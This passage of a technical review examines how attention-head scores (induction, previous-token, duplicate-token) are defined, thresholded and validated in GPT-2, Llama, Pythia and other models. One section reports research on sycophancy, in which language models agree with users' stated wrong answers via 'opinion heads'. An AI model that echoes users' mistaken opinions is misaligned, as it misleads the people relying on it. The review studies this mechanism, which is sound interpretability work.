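The September 2022 correction added to the problem by changing the definition from tokens "preceded by the current token" to tokens "followed by" the current one. The original wording was right, since "b" precedes "c", but it is listed as incorrect in the change log. The new wording again means "a". The sentence about the token that should come next remained, so the definition now contradicts itself. Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, repeats the wording from the methods text on its page about the paper. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the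 induction target correctly.

The errors are probably only in the wording. Olsson and colleagues found that in small attention-only models, their prefix-matching scores correlated well with a measure computed from the weights. This measure is based on how the head's keys use the output of earlier previous-token heads. It is high when the head tends to attend to positions whose preceding token is the same as the current token, which describes "c". If the code had measured attention to "a", the good correlation would be hard to explain.

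Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe a different target for the prefix-matching score. To track a two-layer language model during training, they used 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, each containing "A B" and a later "A". They define the score as attention from the second "A" to the first, and credit the definition to Olsson and colleagues. This is the duplicate-token score, and an ideal induction head would score 0 on it because it attends to "B".

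Yet the score rose during training only for the two heads they identify as induction heads, at about the time the model got better at using earlier context. This suggests that their code measured attention to "B" and only the description is wrong, but the description alone isn't enough to confirm this. A researcher who followed the description literally would mistake duplicate-token heads for induction heads.

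"Previous-token score" also refers to several measurements. Hoogland and colleagues use random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and measure attention only at the last position. Olsson and colleagues average over every position in a sample of ordinary text, while *What Survives the Reset* uses the repeated random block.

Scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match or differ by a known factor. For example, on two copies without chance repeats, the default detect_head score is the diagonal mean multiplied by n/(2n + 1), and on four copies the average of entries is exactly half the summed score. Such factors don't change the ranking of heads within a model, but they affect any fixed threshold. A score of 0.5 can come from a perfect head under one formula and from a head that hits its target half the time under another. No factor can convert a score that excludes the start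 token or measures the wrong column, so those scores have to be recomputed from the attention patterns.

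## What do the tests find in real models, and how high must a score be?

GPT-2 small is the best place to start, because two groups scored all 144 of its heads on nearly the same prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated blocks of 100 tokens sampled from the whole vocabulary. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, used blocks of the same length but sampled only the first 20,000 token IDs, because higher IDs tend to be rarer. They averaged over 128 sequences, and these were their ten highest scores for each function:

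| Rank | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.11: 0.988 | 0.5: 0.703 | 5.1: 0.936 |
| 2 | 3.7: 0.533 | 3.0: 0.660 | 5.5: 0.927 |
| 3 | 6.8: 0.490 | 0.1: 0.133 | 6.9: 0.925 |
| 4 | 2.2: 0.485 | 7.1: 0.045 | 7.10: 0.914 |
| 5 | 5.6: 0.422 | 5.10: 0.042 | 7.2: 0.849 |
| 6 | 3.2: 0.408 | 7.2: 0.039 | 10.1: 0.474 |
| 7 | 2.9: 0.362 | 1.11: 0.030 | 9.9: 0.458 |
| 8 | 3.8: 0.344 | 8.1: 0.026 | 9.6: 0.437 |
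| 9 | 2.5: 0.339 | 7.7: 0.025 | 5.0: 0.425 |
| 10 | 3.6: 0.330 | 9.0: 0.023 | 10.7: 0.367 |

Wang and colleagues' earlier results are very similar. They found the highest previous-token scores in heads 4.11 and 2.2. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among their top three for duplicate tokens, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among their top five for induction. The only difference is that head 2.2 drops from second to fourth for previous tokens, 0.05 behind the head now in second place. The different token pools could explain a gap that small.

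The scores decline differently in each column. Two heads clearly detect duplicates, a third does so weakly, and the rest score close to zero. Five heads have induction scores of about 0.85 or more, and the next highest score is 0.47. One previous-token head has a nearly perfect score, and the scores below it decline gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

### Why the two lists of heads differ

The two groups agree on the scores but not on which heads to label. Wang and colleagues named four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) and three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0). Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads, and they replaced 0.10 with 0.5 in the list of duplicate-token heads.

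Wang and colleagues identified the heads using the task with Mary and John. They replaced one head's output with the output it produced on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change affect only chosen later heads. If the model's preference for "Mary" then shifted, the head mattered for the task. They ran the random-token test afterwards to check whether the heads behaved the same way outside the task.

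Some heads that mattered for the task have unclear attention patterns. At the second "John", head 5.8 gives less than 10% of its attention to the token after the first "John", although only the start token gets more. Head 5.9 attends to that token too, but also to tokens before the name. Wang and colleagues called both "fuzzy" induction heads, and unsurprisingly neither reaches the top ten on random tokens. Head 0.10, which detects duplicates mainly when they are names, doesn't stand out on random tokens either.

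Yamagiwa and colleagues instead used the scores to assign labels, giving the previous-token or induction label to every head in the top ten that the earlier work had not labelled. This produced ten previous-token heads and six induction heads: 5.0, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. Head 5.1 has the highest induction score in the model, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in their circuit for the name task.

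Neither list is wrong, because one contains heads that matter for a particular task and the other contains heads that attend in a particular way on random tokens. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the earlier paper's plot already showed a large duplicate-token score for head 0.5 and a small one for head 0.10.

### Larger and newer models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, scored the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3-8B on four copies of a 50-token block. About 31 heads (3%) scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98. An average over all target entries on four copies cannot exceed 0.5, so they must have summed the attention to each token's targets or counted only one target per token. InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads, also had high-scoring heads, and in both models these were spread over many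 layers.

Google's Gemma-2-2B has a similar peak, with *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reporting an induction score of 0.94 for head 15.0, the highest of the model's 208 heads. The paper also ranked the heads by how far they depart from their predicted average behaviour at individual positions in ordinary text, and head 15.0 came only 203rd. The paper interprets this as a sign that the head stays inactive until a repeat triggers it. If so, a survey that used only ordinary text could easily miss it.

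*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values. It found high induction scores scattered across the layers and heads of the larger Pythia models, and the number of high-scoring heads increased with model size. In Qwen2.5, the high scores were mostly concentrated in fewer heads, in the middle and later layers. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, had one dominant head in layer 8. Xu also identified an induction head in that layer, using a different prompt.

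The two families differ in training data and many other choices, as well as in architecture, which the title gives as the cause. Llama-3-8B also uses grouped-query attention, and its high-scoring heads occur in more than one part of the model. Grouped-query attention alone therefore doesn't seem to determine where induction heads form.

Induction scores were much lower in a model with a different attention design. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a small shared vector. They found five induction heads out of 192, all in layer 12, with scores from 0.19 to 0.25. The three best previous-token heads scored from 0.95 to 0.97.

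These induction scores are not comparable with the others. S and colleagues measured them on 50 passages of children's stories, each 64 tokens long. Many tokens in a short story have no earlier match, or were followed by a different token last time, so even a good induction head may score low. The heads could still be weak, but finding out would require a test on repeated random tokens. It would also help to train a model with ordinary attention on the same data, since one model is not enough to establish that latent attention caused the heads to gather in one layer.

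A list of heads applies only to the training run that produced the model. *What Survives the Reset* reports training the same randomly initialised 12-layer model three times, with different data orders, tokenisers and embeddings. Induction heads formed in 12 places across the three runs, and no two runs shared a place. Further training seems to change a model's induction heads less. Xu found that the same five heads in a GPT-2-style model passed the induction test before and after its training switched from one collection of web text to another.

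### What would a head score by chance?

The usual baseline is a head that spreads its attention evenly. At position p, it gives each available position a weight of 1/(p + 1), counting the start token as position 0. With two copies of a 50-token block, the second copy fills positions 51 to 100, so the chance level for induction is the mean of 1/52, 1/53 and so on up to 1/101, which is about 0.014. For longer blocks of n tokens, it is close to (ln 2)/n, or about 0.69/n.

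The chance level for duplicates is the same. For previous tokens it is about 0.042, three times higher, because that score also averages over the beginning of the prompt, where a head can attend to only a few positions.

*What Survives the Reset* gives the chance score as 1/128, or about 0.008, for its blocks of 128 tokens. But a head in the second copy can always attend to more than 128 positions, and attention spread evenly over them would score about 0.005. The paper's untrained model scored about 0.006, which is closer to the lower figure.

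This correction for chance hardly matters when a good head scores 0.9, but it becomes important with very short blocks. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* trained models that could read as few as four tokens at a time, and shortened the block to half of what the model could read. Attention spread evenly across the tokens scores about 0.08 on blocks of eight tokens and 0.29 on blocks of two, so a cut-off of 0.3 would be almost meaningless for the shortest blocks. The paper compared its scores with those of random attention and concluded that no induction heads formed in models limited to 16 tokens or fewer.

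Researchers also often report only the score of a model's best head. The best of several hundred untrained heads will score somewhat above their average, so the right comparison is with the best head of an untrained model.

### Where to draw the line

Beating chance is a low bar. With a block of 50 tokens, a score of 0.1 is about seven times the chance level, but the head still gives 90% of its attention to something else. Most papers therefore set a much higher cut-off, though they rarely explain the value. *What Survives the Reset* uses 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads. Applied to Yamagiwa and colleagues' scores for GPT-2 small, different cut-offs would select these numbers of heads:

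| Cut-off | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 10 | 3 | at least 10 |
| 0.3 | at least 10 | 2 | at least 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A cut-off of 0.5 for previous-token heads would exclude head 2.2, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues traced as inputs to the induction heads. A cut-off of 0.3 for duplicate-token heads would exclude head 0.1. For induction heads, any cut-off between about 0.48 and 0.84 selects the same five heads, but the usual cut-off of 0.3 is below that range.

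*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the cut-off to each model within fixed limits. The rule sorts the heads by induction score and finds the elbow, the point on the resulting curve furthest from a straight line between its two ends. Heads above 0.3 always count as induction heads, heads below 0.1 never do, and the elbow sets the cut-off between those values. On Yamagiwa and colleagues' scores, the rule would keep at least ten heads, because all ten in the table exceed 0.3.

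One of those ten is head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had classified as a head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to. They found that such heads also lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens. Only a copying score can reliably exclude a head like this.

Ranking is another way to avoid a fixed cut-off. Crosbie and Shutova selected the top 1% and 3% of heads for their later experiments. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* worked down from the highest score and drew its comparison heads from outside the top 300. However, ranking always returns some heads, even from a model with no induction heads.

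Claims that a head is not an induction head also depend on a cut-off. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* concluded that heads carrying a user's stated opinion are not typical induction heads, because neither their prefix-matching nor their copying scores were high. That conclusion is safe for scores near chance, but much less clear for scores between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Xu's ratio to even attention

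Xu's selectivity score is a head's attention to its target divided by a baseline for evenly spread attention. The published baseline is 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the prompt and k is the number of target positions. Xu's prompts have 256 tokens and, for induction, a single target, so the baseline is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Attention cannot exceed 1, so this formula limits the ratio to 255. Xu reports ratios in the thousands, and 98 million for one previous-token head, so the calculation must have used a different baseline. In another experiment in the same paper, Xu divides by the average attention that the head actually gives to each other position, which would explain the large numbers. A head with a ratio of r would then give its target roughly r/(r + 255) of its attention. The table converts Xu's cut-offs using both baselines.

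| Ratio | What Xu uses it for | Attention, published formula | Attention, measured baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | giving a head a label | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | selecting induction heads | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 100 | selecting previous-token heads | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The induction cut-off is lower than the 0.3 that other papers use, but the same head would probably score higher on a repeated block than on Xu's harder prompt.

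The ratio still depends on prompt length. With the measured baseline, a ratio of 50 means 44% of a head's attention at 64 tokens, 16% at 256 and 5% at 1,024. A head that gives its induction target 30% of its attention at every length would therefore pass a threshold of 50 at 256 tokens but fail it at 64.

Very large ratios also exaggerate small differences. The two strongest previous-token heads in Pythia 1B have ratios of 98 million and 1.1 million, but both would give the previous token more than 99.9% of their attention. The third has a ratio of 770 and would still give the previous token about 75%.

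The number of extreme previous-token heads varies between models. GPT-2 small has one, head 4.11, which scores far above the rest. Pythia 1B has two, and the model that S and colleagues trained has at least three scoring about 0.95 or more. Xu's suggestion that every model has exactly one, based on finding one in each of three models, therefore does not hold in general.

Unlike most cut-offs, Xu's value of 50 has a stated reason. In Pythia 410M, removing all 11 heads above it reduced the model's accuracy on the induction prompt to zero. Xu applied the same value to three larger models, then checked it by trying others. The best value varied:

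- **OLMoE**, a model that uses only part of its network for each token, has the same four heads above 30 and above 50, so the choice makes little difference.
- **OLMo 1B** has two heads above 100, and they account for almost the whole effect. A cut-off of 50 adds one more.
- **Pythia 1B** has three heads above 50, six above 30 and eleven above 10, and the extra heads still contribute a little.

A cut-off is most trustworthy when moving it barely changes which heads qualify, as in OLMoE. Pythia 1B has no clear boundary, so a reported count such as "three induction heads" depends partly on the paper's choice of cut-off.

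To estimate how large a ratio could arise by chance, Xu also repeated the calculation 500 times for each model, replacing the induction target with a random position in the prompt. Xu used the 99th percentile of the results as a noise floor. This threshold is more realistic than one that assumes even attention, because real heads concentrate their attention even when they are not performing induction. The table converts Xu's percentages into approximate numbers of heads.

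| Model | Heads | Above the noise floor | Above a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 71 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 70 | 4 |

The heads that attend to the induction target slightly more than chance would predict far outnumber those that pass the cut-off. Some of the heads below the cut-off may be weak induction heads. Others may spread their attention around the earlier copy of the token and reach the induction target only because it is adjacent. Comparing attention to the target with attention to random positions would not distinguish the two.

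Xu recommends a ratio of 2 as a first filter and reports that it keeps 21–38% of heads. Xu also describes this ratio as above every model's noise floor. The two claims conflict, because only 4.7% of OLMo 1B's heads are above its noise floor, so a higher cut-off could keep at most 4.7% of them. The noise floors are therefore better used as a rough guide than as exact limits.

### When one head fits several labels

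Many surveys label each head by its highest score. This works for a head like 4.11, but it hides the other roles of heads that do more than one thing. Head 11.14 of Pythia 410M has a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Given the measured baseline, it puts roughly 53% of its attention on the first token and 33% on the induction target. Its label would be "first-token", yet removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction prompt.

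The problem is worst in models where most heads rest on the first token. In Xu's detailed figures for the three models of about a billion active parameters, the share of such heads ranges from 54% in Pythia 1B to 78% in OLMo 1B, so the general figure of at least 70% does not hold for all three. The share was only 20% in the GPT-2-style model trained on web text. A survey that gives each head one label could therefore report far fewer induction heads in OLMo 1B simply because more of its heads rest on the first token.

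A head's label can also change as the model learns. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), a companion paper by Xu, applies the same test to three models at different stages of training. Induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training, and the first-token pattern came later. A head could therefore lose its induction label during training even though it can still perform induction.

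Xu's solution is to screen every head for one function at a time, ignoring the other scores. Among the 80 heads of Pythia 410M that ranked highest on a separate measure of specialisation, only one had induction as its strongest pattern. Screening all 384 heads for induction found 11 with a ratio above 50. Many of those 11 were not among the 80, so labelling each head by its strongest pattern was only part of the reason they were missed.

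GPT-2 small has similar cases. Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured attention to the current token, and head 0.1 scored 0.918 for this but only 0.133 for attention to duplicate tokens. Classified by its highest score, it is a current-token head, though Wang and colleagues found that it detects duplicates in the name task.

Head 0.5 scored 0.639 for the current token and 0.703 for duplicates. These add up to more than 1 because the first score averages over both copies and the second covers only the repeat. In the second copy, the head can give at most 30% of its attention to the current token, so in the first copy it must give at least 98%. It attends to the current token when that token is new, and mostly to the earlier occurrence when it is a repeat. A single label would not describe both behaviors. The pattern suggests that the head attends to matching tokens, with more weight on an earlier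 match if there is one.

Existing labels can also distort a list. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.1 have higher induction scores than 5.0, but Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled only 5.0 as an induction head. The other three already had labels as heads that copy names or as backups for them. Their high scores suggest that copying names and continuing a repeated sequence may be partly the same ability. Wang and colleagues likewise found that most of the name-copying heads raise the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens.

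A head with one dominant pattern may still get a different label elsewhere in the prompt. Xu repeated the classification of the GPT-2-style model at five reading positions. Of the 14 heads that attended mainly to the current token at the last position, 11 kept that label at all five, as did 7 of the 9 previous-token heads. About one in five of these labels therefore depended on the reading position. Averaging over every position in a repeated block reduces this problem. One run of the model provides all the scores, so reporting the full set for each head takes almost no extra computation.

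## Does a high score show what the head does?

A high induction score is direct evidence only that, on a repeated block of random tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Researchers often also take it as evidence that the model relies on the head to continue a repeated sequence, and that continuing repeats is what the head does in ordinary text. A head can score high without these stronger claims being true. For example, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small scores well for induction but belongs to a type that lowers the logit of the correct next token.

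### Checking the scores against the weights

A model's weights don't depend on any prompt, so they offer an independent check on the scores. Olsson and colleagues made this check in small attention-only models, which lack the feed-forward layers that normally follow each attention layer. For each head they took four steps:

1. Measure how much attention every earlier head gives to the previous token on a sample of text.
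2. For each earlier head, multiply the weight matrices along the path from a token's code, through that head, into the keys of the head under test. This gives a table showing how well the query for each possible current token matches the key for each possible preceding token.
3. Add the tables together, giving more weight to the earlier heads that attend most to the previous token.
4. Add up the diagonal of the combined table, where the current token and the preceding token are the same.

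A large total is a sign of the two-step circuit. Because the totals agree well with the induction scores, a high score in these models is good evidence of the circuit as well as the attention pattern.

There is no such check for large models, where feed-forward layers make the weights much harder to analyse. A different circuit can also produce the same attention pattern. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one that starts with a head attending to earlier occurrences of the current token. This head copies their position codes to the current position, and the induction head then shifts the code forward by one to find its target. This circuit uses a duplicate-token head instead of the usual previous-token head, but both circuits produce the same stripe and the same induction score.

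### Replacing real attention with an ideal pattern

Another approach is to replace a head's attention with the pattern its label implies and see how well the model still predicts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in its comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper. It measured the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse:

share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the ideal pattern) / (loss without the head − normal loss)

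Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution, so the label describes that head's attention almost completely. For the induction head, the single-token matching rule described earlier recovered about 65%, and the rule for pairs added another 10%. The remaining quarter or so depended on attention that neither rule captures.

Redwood later tested the textbook circuit itself with causal scrubbing, which feeds unrelated text into every part of the computation that should not matter under a given hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should not get worse. The model had two layers of eight heads each, including two induction heads, and Redwood measured its loss only after tokens where repetition tends to be a useful clue. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when Redwood fed the induction heads unrelated text. The table shows how much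 of that difference each hypothesis recovered, first for the queries, keys and values separately and then for all three at once.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook two-step circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| + average attention of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| + information from the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
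| + heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| + exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 35% here is consistent with the 65% from the earlier test because the ideal-pattern test covers only where the head attends, while scrubbing also covers how the head computes where to attend and what information it takes from those positions.

Variengien, a co-author of the study of the name task, discusses these results in *Some common confusion about induction heads*. The post leaves open whether the textbook account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on". The refinements suggest that it is mostly true but missing details. Much of the gap in the queries closed once the hypothesis allowed for first-layer heads that process the current token before the induction head uses it. The query still represents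 the current token, but in processed form.

The previous-token head in this model also had exceptions that a random block would hardly reveal. In "I've", where the apostrophe took up two tokens, the head skipped it and attended from "ve" to "I". It tended to attend two tokens back after "a" or "an", and it gave more attention than usual to the current token at full stops. A head can have all of these exceptions and still get a high previous-token score.

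### Removing the heads

To find out whether a model relies on a head, researchers ablate (remove) it. Olsson and colleagues ablated the heads of their small models one at a time and measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the attention-only models, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. There was at least one exception in a six-layer model with feed-forward layers, where removing one induction head increased in-context learning.

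Olsson and colleagues kept every other head's attention pattern fixed during these ablations. This isolates what a head passes on through the values, but it also preserves whatever a previous-token head contributed to keys in later layers. The experiment therefore can't show how much induction depends on previous-token heads. They also didn't run ablations on their larger models, which go up to 13 billion parameters.

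Crosbie and Shutova ran ablations on larger models, using tasks that the models had to learn from examples in the prompt. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores and replaced each head's output with its average output on other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads, with the same number from each layer.

In the repetition task, the model must label a string of letters "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In the word-pair task, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

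| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repetition, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The ablations show that the high-scoring heads matter more than other heads in the same layers, but they also suggest that these heads do more than the random-token test measures. Exact matching would not be enough for these tasks, because the label follows a colon, and both "Foo" and "Bar" have followed colons earlier in the prompt. The heads, or others that feed into them, must also use the pattern of the letters or the categories of the words.

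Crosbie and Shutova found similar effects on ordinary language tasks, where they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top-scoring 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task about whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task it cut the benefit by 113%, so accuracy was slightly lower with the examples than without them. But on hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between ablating high-scoring heads and ablating random ones.

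A second experiment left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed a token similar to the current one, such as the labels after earlier colons. Doing this to the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3% in Llama-3-8B and 72.1% in InternLM2-20B, close to the results of full ablation. This links most of the effect to induction-like attention rather than to something else the heads do.

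For the top 3% of heads in InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern reduced accuracy to 61.2%, below the 72.5% after full ablation. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern, but it may also be a side effect of the method. The blocked attention moves to other tokens, so the head may add misleading information instead of none.

As Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge, neither experiment shows that these heads are the only ones that matter for learning from examples. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) cites 2025 work in which Yin and Steinhardt argue that function vector heads also drive in-context learning. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate.

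Saanum and colleagues' own ablations used harder sequences of random tokens. They arranged eight tokens in four orders and repeated each order eight times, shuffling the repeats. Each token can then have several successors, so the model has to work out from context which order it is in. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating an equal number of random non-induction heads had little effect, though Saanum and colleagues do not report matching them by layer.

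They also ablated head 13.4 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which attends to the previous token. If the textbook circuit were right, an induction head in the next layer, 14.3, should then have had trouble finding successors. It still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the one from the right context. Other previous-token heads may have supplied the basic match. Either way, 13.4's contribution could not have been inferred from its previous-token pattern alone.

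### How strong is the evidence from low baselines?

Xu set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and compared the result with zeroing random heads from the same layers, which is a good control. But even the intact models rarely predicted the repeated token, so the table converts Xu's percentages into correct answers out of 2,000.

| Model | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Previous-token heads ablated |
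|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 5 | 88 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 1 | 44 | 0 |
| OLMoE | 96 | 0 | 26 | 6 |

In OLMo 1B, the whole effect is a drop from 20 correct answers to 1. That is probably more than noise, but we can infer little from it about a model that performs the task well. The GPT-2-style model had a higher baseline accuracy of 16.1%. Ablating three induction heads and three previous-token heads together reduced its accuracy to 0.85%, while ablating random heads left it at 10.6%. Ablating any one of the induction heads alone reduced accuracy by 5–10 percentage points, and ablating any one of the previous-token heads alone reduced it by at most one point.

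As a group, however, the previous-token heads in the larger models were as necessary as the induction heads. Ablating either group eliminated almost all correct answers, so ablation can show that the model needs a head without showing which step the head performs. Xu reports identical random-head control results for the two groups, although the groups differ in size and layers. The random-head column may therefore not be a separate control for the previous-token heads.

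The choice of random heads can also affect the result greatly. Xu tried nine random selections for each model, this time matching a larger set of induction heads with a selectivity ratio of at least 10. In Pythia 1B, accuracy after ablation ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Ablating one of the random selections therefore made the model almost nine times as accurate, and Xu could not find out why. But in all three models, ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating any of the nine random selections, which is stronger evidence than a comparison with a single random set.

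### What the heads do on ordinary text

Some of the effects carry over from random tokens to natural text. Xu tested OLMoE on web text at positions where the next token had already appeared. Ablating the model's four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore help with repetition in natural text too, but the test covered only positions where induction could help, so it doesn't show what the heads do elsewhere.

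Olsson and colleagues give three examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. All three heads pass the random-token test, but they behave very differently on meaningful text:

| Head | Induction score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

A higher induction score doesn't mean that a head is more specialised in literal repetition. Of the three heads, the one that simply copies text has the lowest score. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, even where the word order differs. The pattern-matching head works on lists with lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. About 65% of its attention from the colons goes to numbers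 on lines with the same categories.

Variengien suggests in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that some heads do complicated work on natural text and "fall back" on induction when random tokens leave no other useful clue. Olsson and colleagues propose a related explanation, in which the head does a general kind of matching and exact copying is the simplest case. Translating English into English, for example, is the same as copying it. Either kind of head would score high on random tokens, as would a head that specializes in exact repeats, so a high score doesn't show which of the three a head is.

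Text that contains both a repeat and another clue is more informative. Saanum and colleagues used a prompt that mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, then ends with a sentence about the Alamo and the word "San". Both "Antonio" and "Francisco" are induction targets, but only "Antonio" fits the clue about the Alamo. Head 19.3 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio", while head 2.3 divided its attention about evenly, although both heads had passed the standard test on random tokens repeated twice. A similar difference appeared across 32 such prompts.

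In the name task, too, heads that meet the same behavioural definition have different jobs within a single circuit. Variengien points out that heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small are all in the top 10% on both induction and copying scores. But 9.6 and 9.9 copy the answer, while 5.5 and 6.9 help to steer those two indirectly, via an intermediate group of heads.

### Two definitions of an induction head

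Variengien argues more broadly that "induction head" can mean either a head that uses Elhage and colleagues' two-step mechanism or one that meets Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition. A head that uses the mechanism will also show the behaviour, but showing the behaviour doesn't prove that a head uses the mechanism. Variengien finds that later papers often introduce induction heads by describing the mechanism, then cite evidence about heads identified by behaviour, as if researchers had already traced the circuit in large models.

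Olsson and colleagues explain that they chose a behavioural definition because they wanted to compare models of very different sizes and could not analyse the weights of the large ones. They checked the definition against the weights where they could. They also describe the scores as a continuum and present the translation and pattern-matching heads as evidence that induction heads do more than the definition requires. Variengien accepts this and thinks the continuous scores were probably meant as a starting point for investigating a head. The criticism therefore applies mainly to how others use the definition. Crosbie and Shutova avoid the problem by stating that they study behavioural induction heads and that the score is only a proxy for the mechanism.

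### Using the scores to rule out induction

The scores are stronger evidence when used to show that a head is not performing induction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (September 2026) used them to test an alternative explanation for why models agree with users who are wrong. The study identified ten "opinion heads" in the first half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry the user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest with their outputs from a prompt without the opinion reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

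Induction was an obvious alternative explanation. The user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". An ordinary induction head would continue the repeated phrase with "B" without representing anyone's opinion.

To test this, the study scored all 1,024 heads on 30 repeated random blocks of 50 tokens. It classified a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% for both induction and copying. Seven heads qualified, and none of the ten opinion heads did. All ten had copying scores near zero, so their exclusion doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

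The top 5% is also a fairly generous cut-off for the induction score. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher, so a head could probably qualify with a lower score, which makes a failure to qualify more convincing. But the induction score alone can establish little, since only seven of the roughly 51 heads in the top 5% for induction were also in the top 5% for copying.

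The copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the next token. An opinion head acts through later heads that retrieve the answer, so it could have a low copying score even if it found the opinion by induction. The study therefore also tested ordinary-language prompts in which the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words or its letter. For example, the user wrote "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of "hydrogen". Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before, although the opinion no longer contained a token that an induction head could copy into the answer.

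## Which heads and functions do these prompts miss?

A head with a low score can still affect the model's answers, as the opinion heads show. They don't perform induction, but *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that removing just one of them raised the share of correct answers by up to 44 percentage points on questions where the user's wrong opinion had misled the model. A survey of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random tokens would have given researchers little reason to look at these heads.

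Cases like this support a general objection to designed prompts:

1. A designed prompt contains only the structure that its author put in.
2. A score covers only the positions that its author named in advance.
3. If a head's function depends on some other structure, or directs attention to other positions, it therefore leaves no mark on the score.
4. So a low score doesn't show that a head is idle, and a survey with designed prompts can test suspected functions but can't discover new ones.

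*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) makes a similar criticism of attention-head research in general. Researchers typically choose tasks or inputs, find the heads that matter for them, and name the heads accordingly. According to the paper, this produces a crude list of separate labels that hides how heads relate to one another and poorly describes heads that do several things.

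### How much do the scores leave out?

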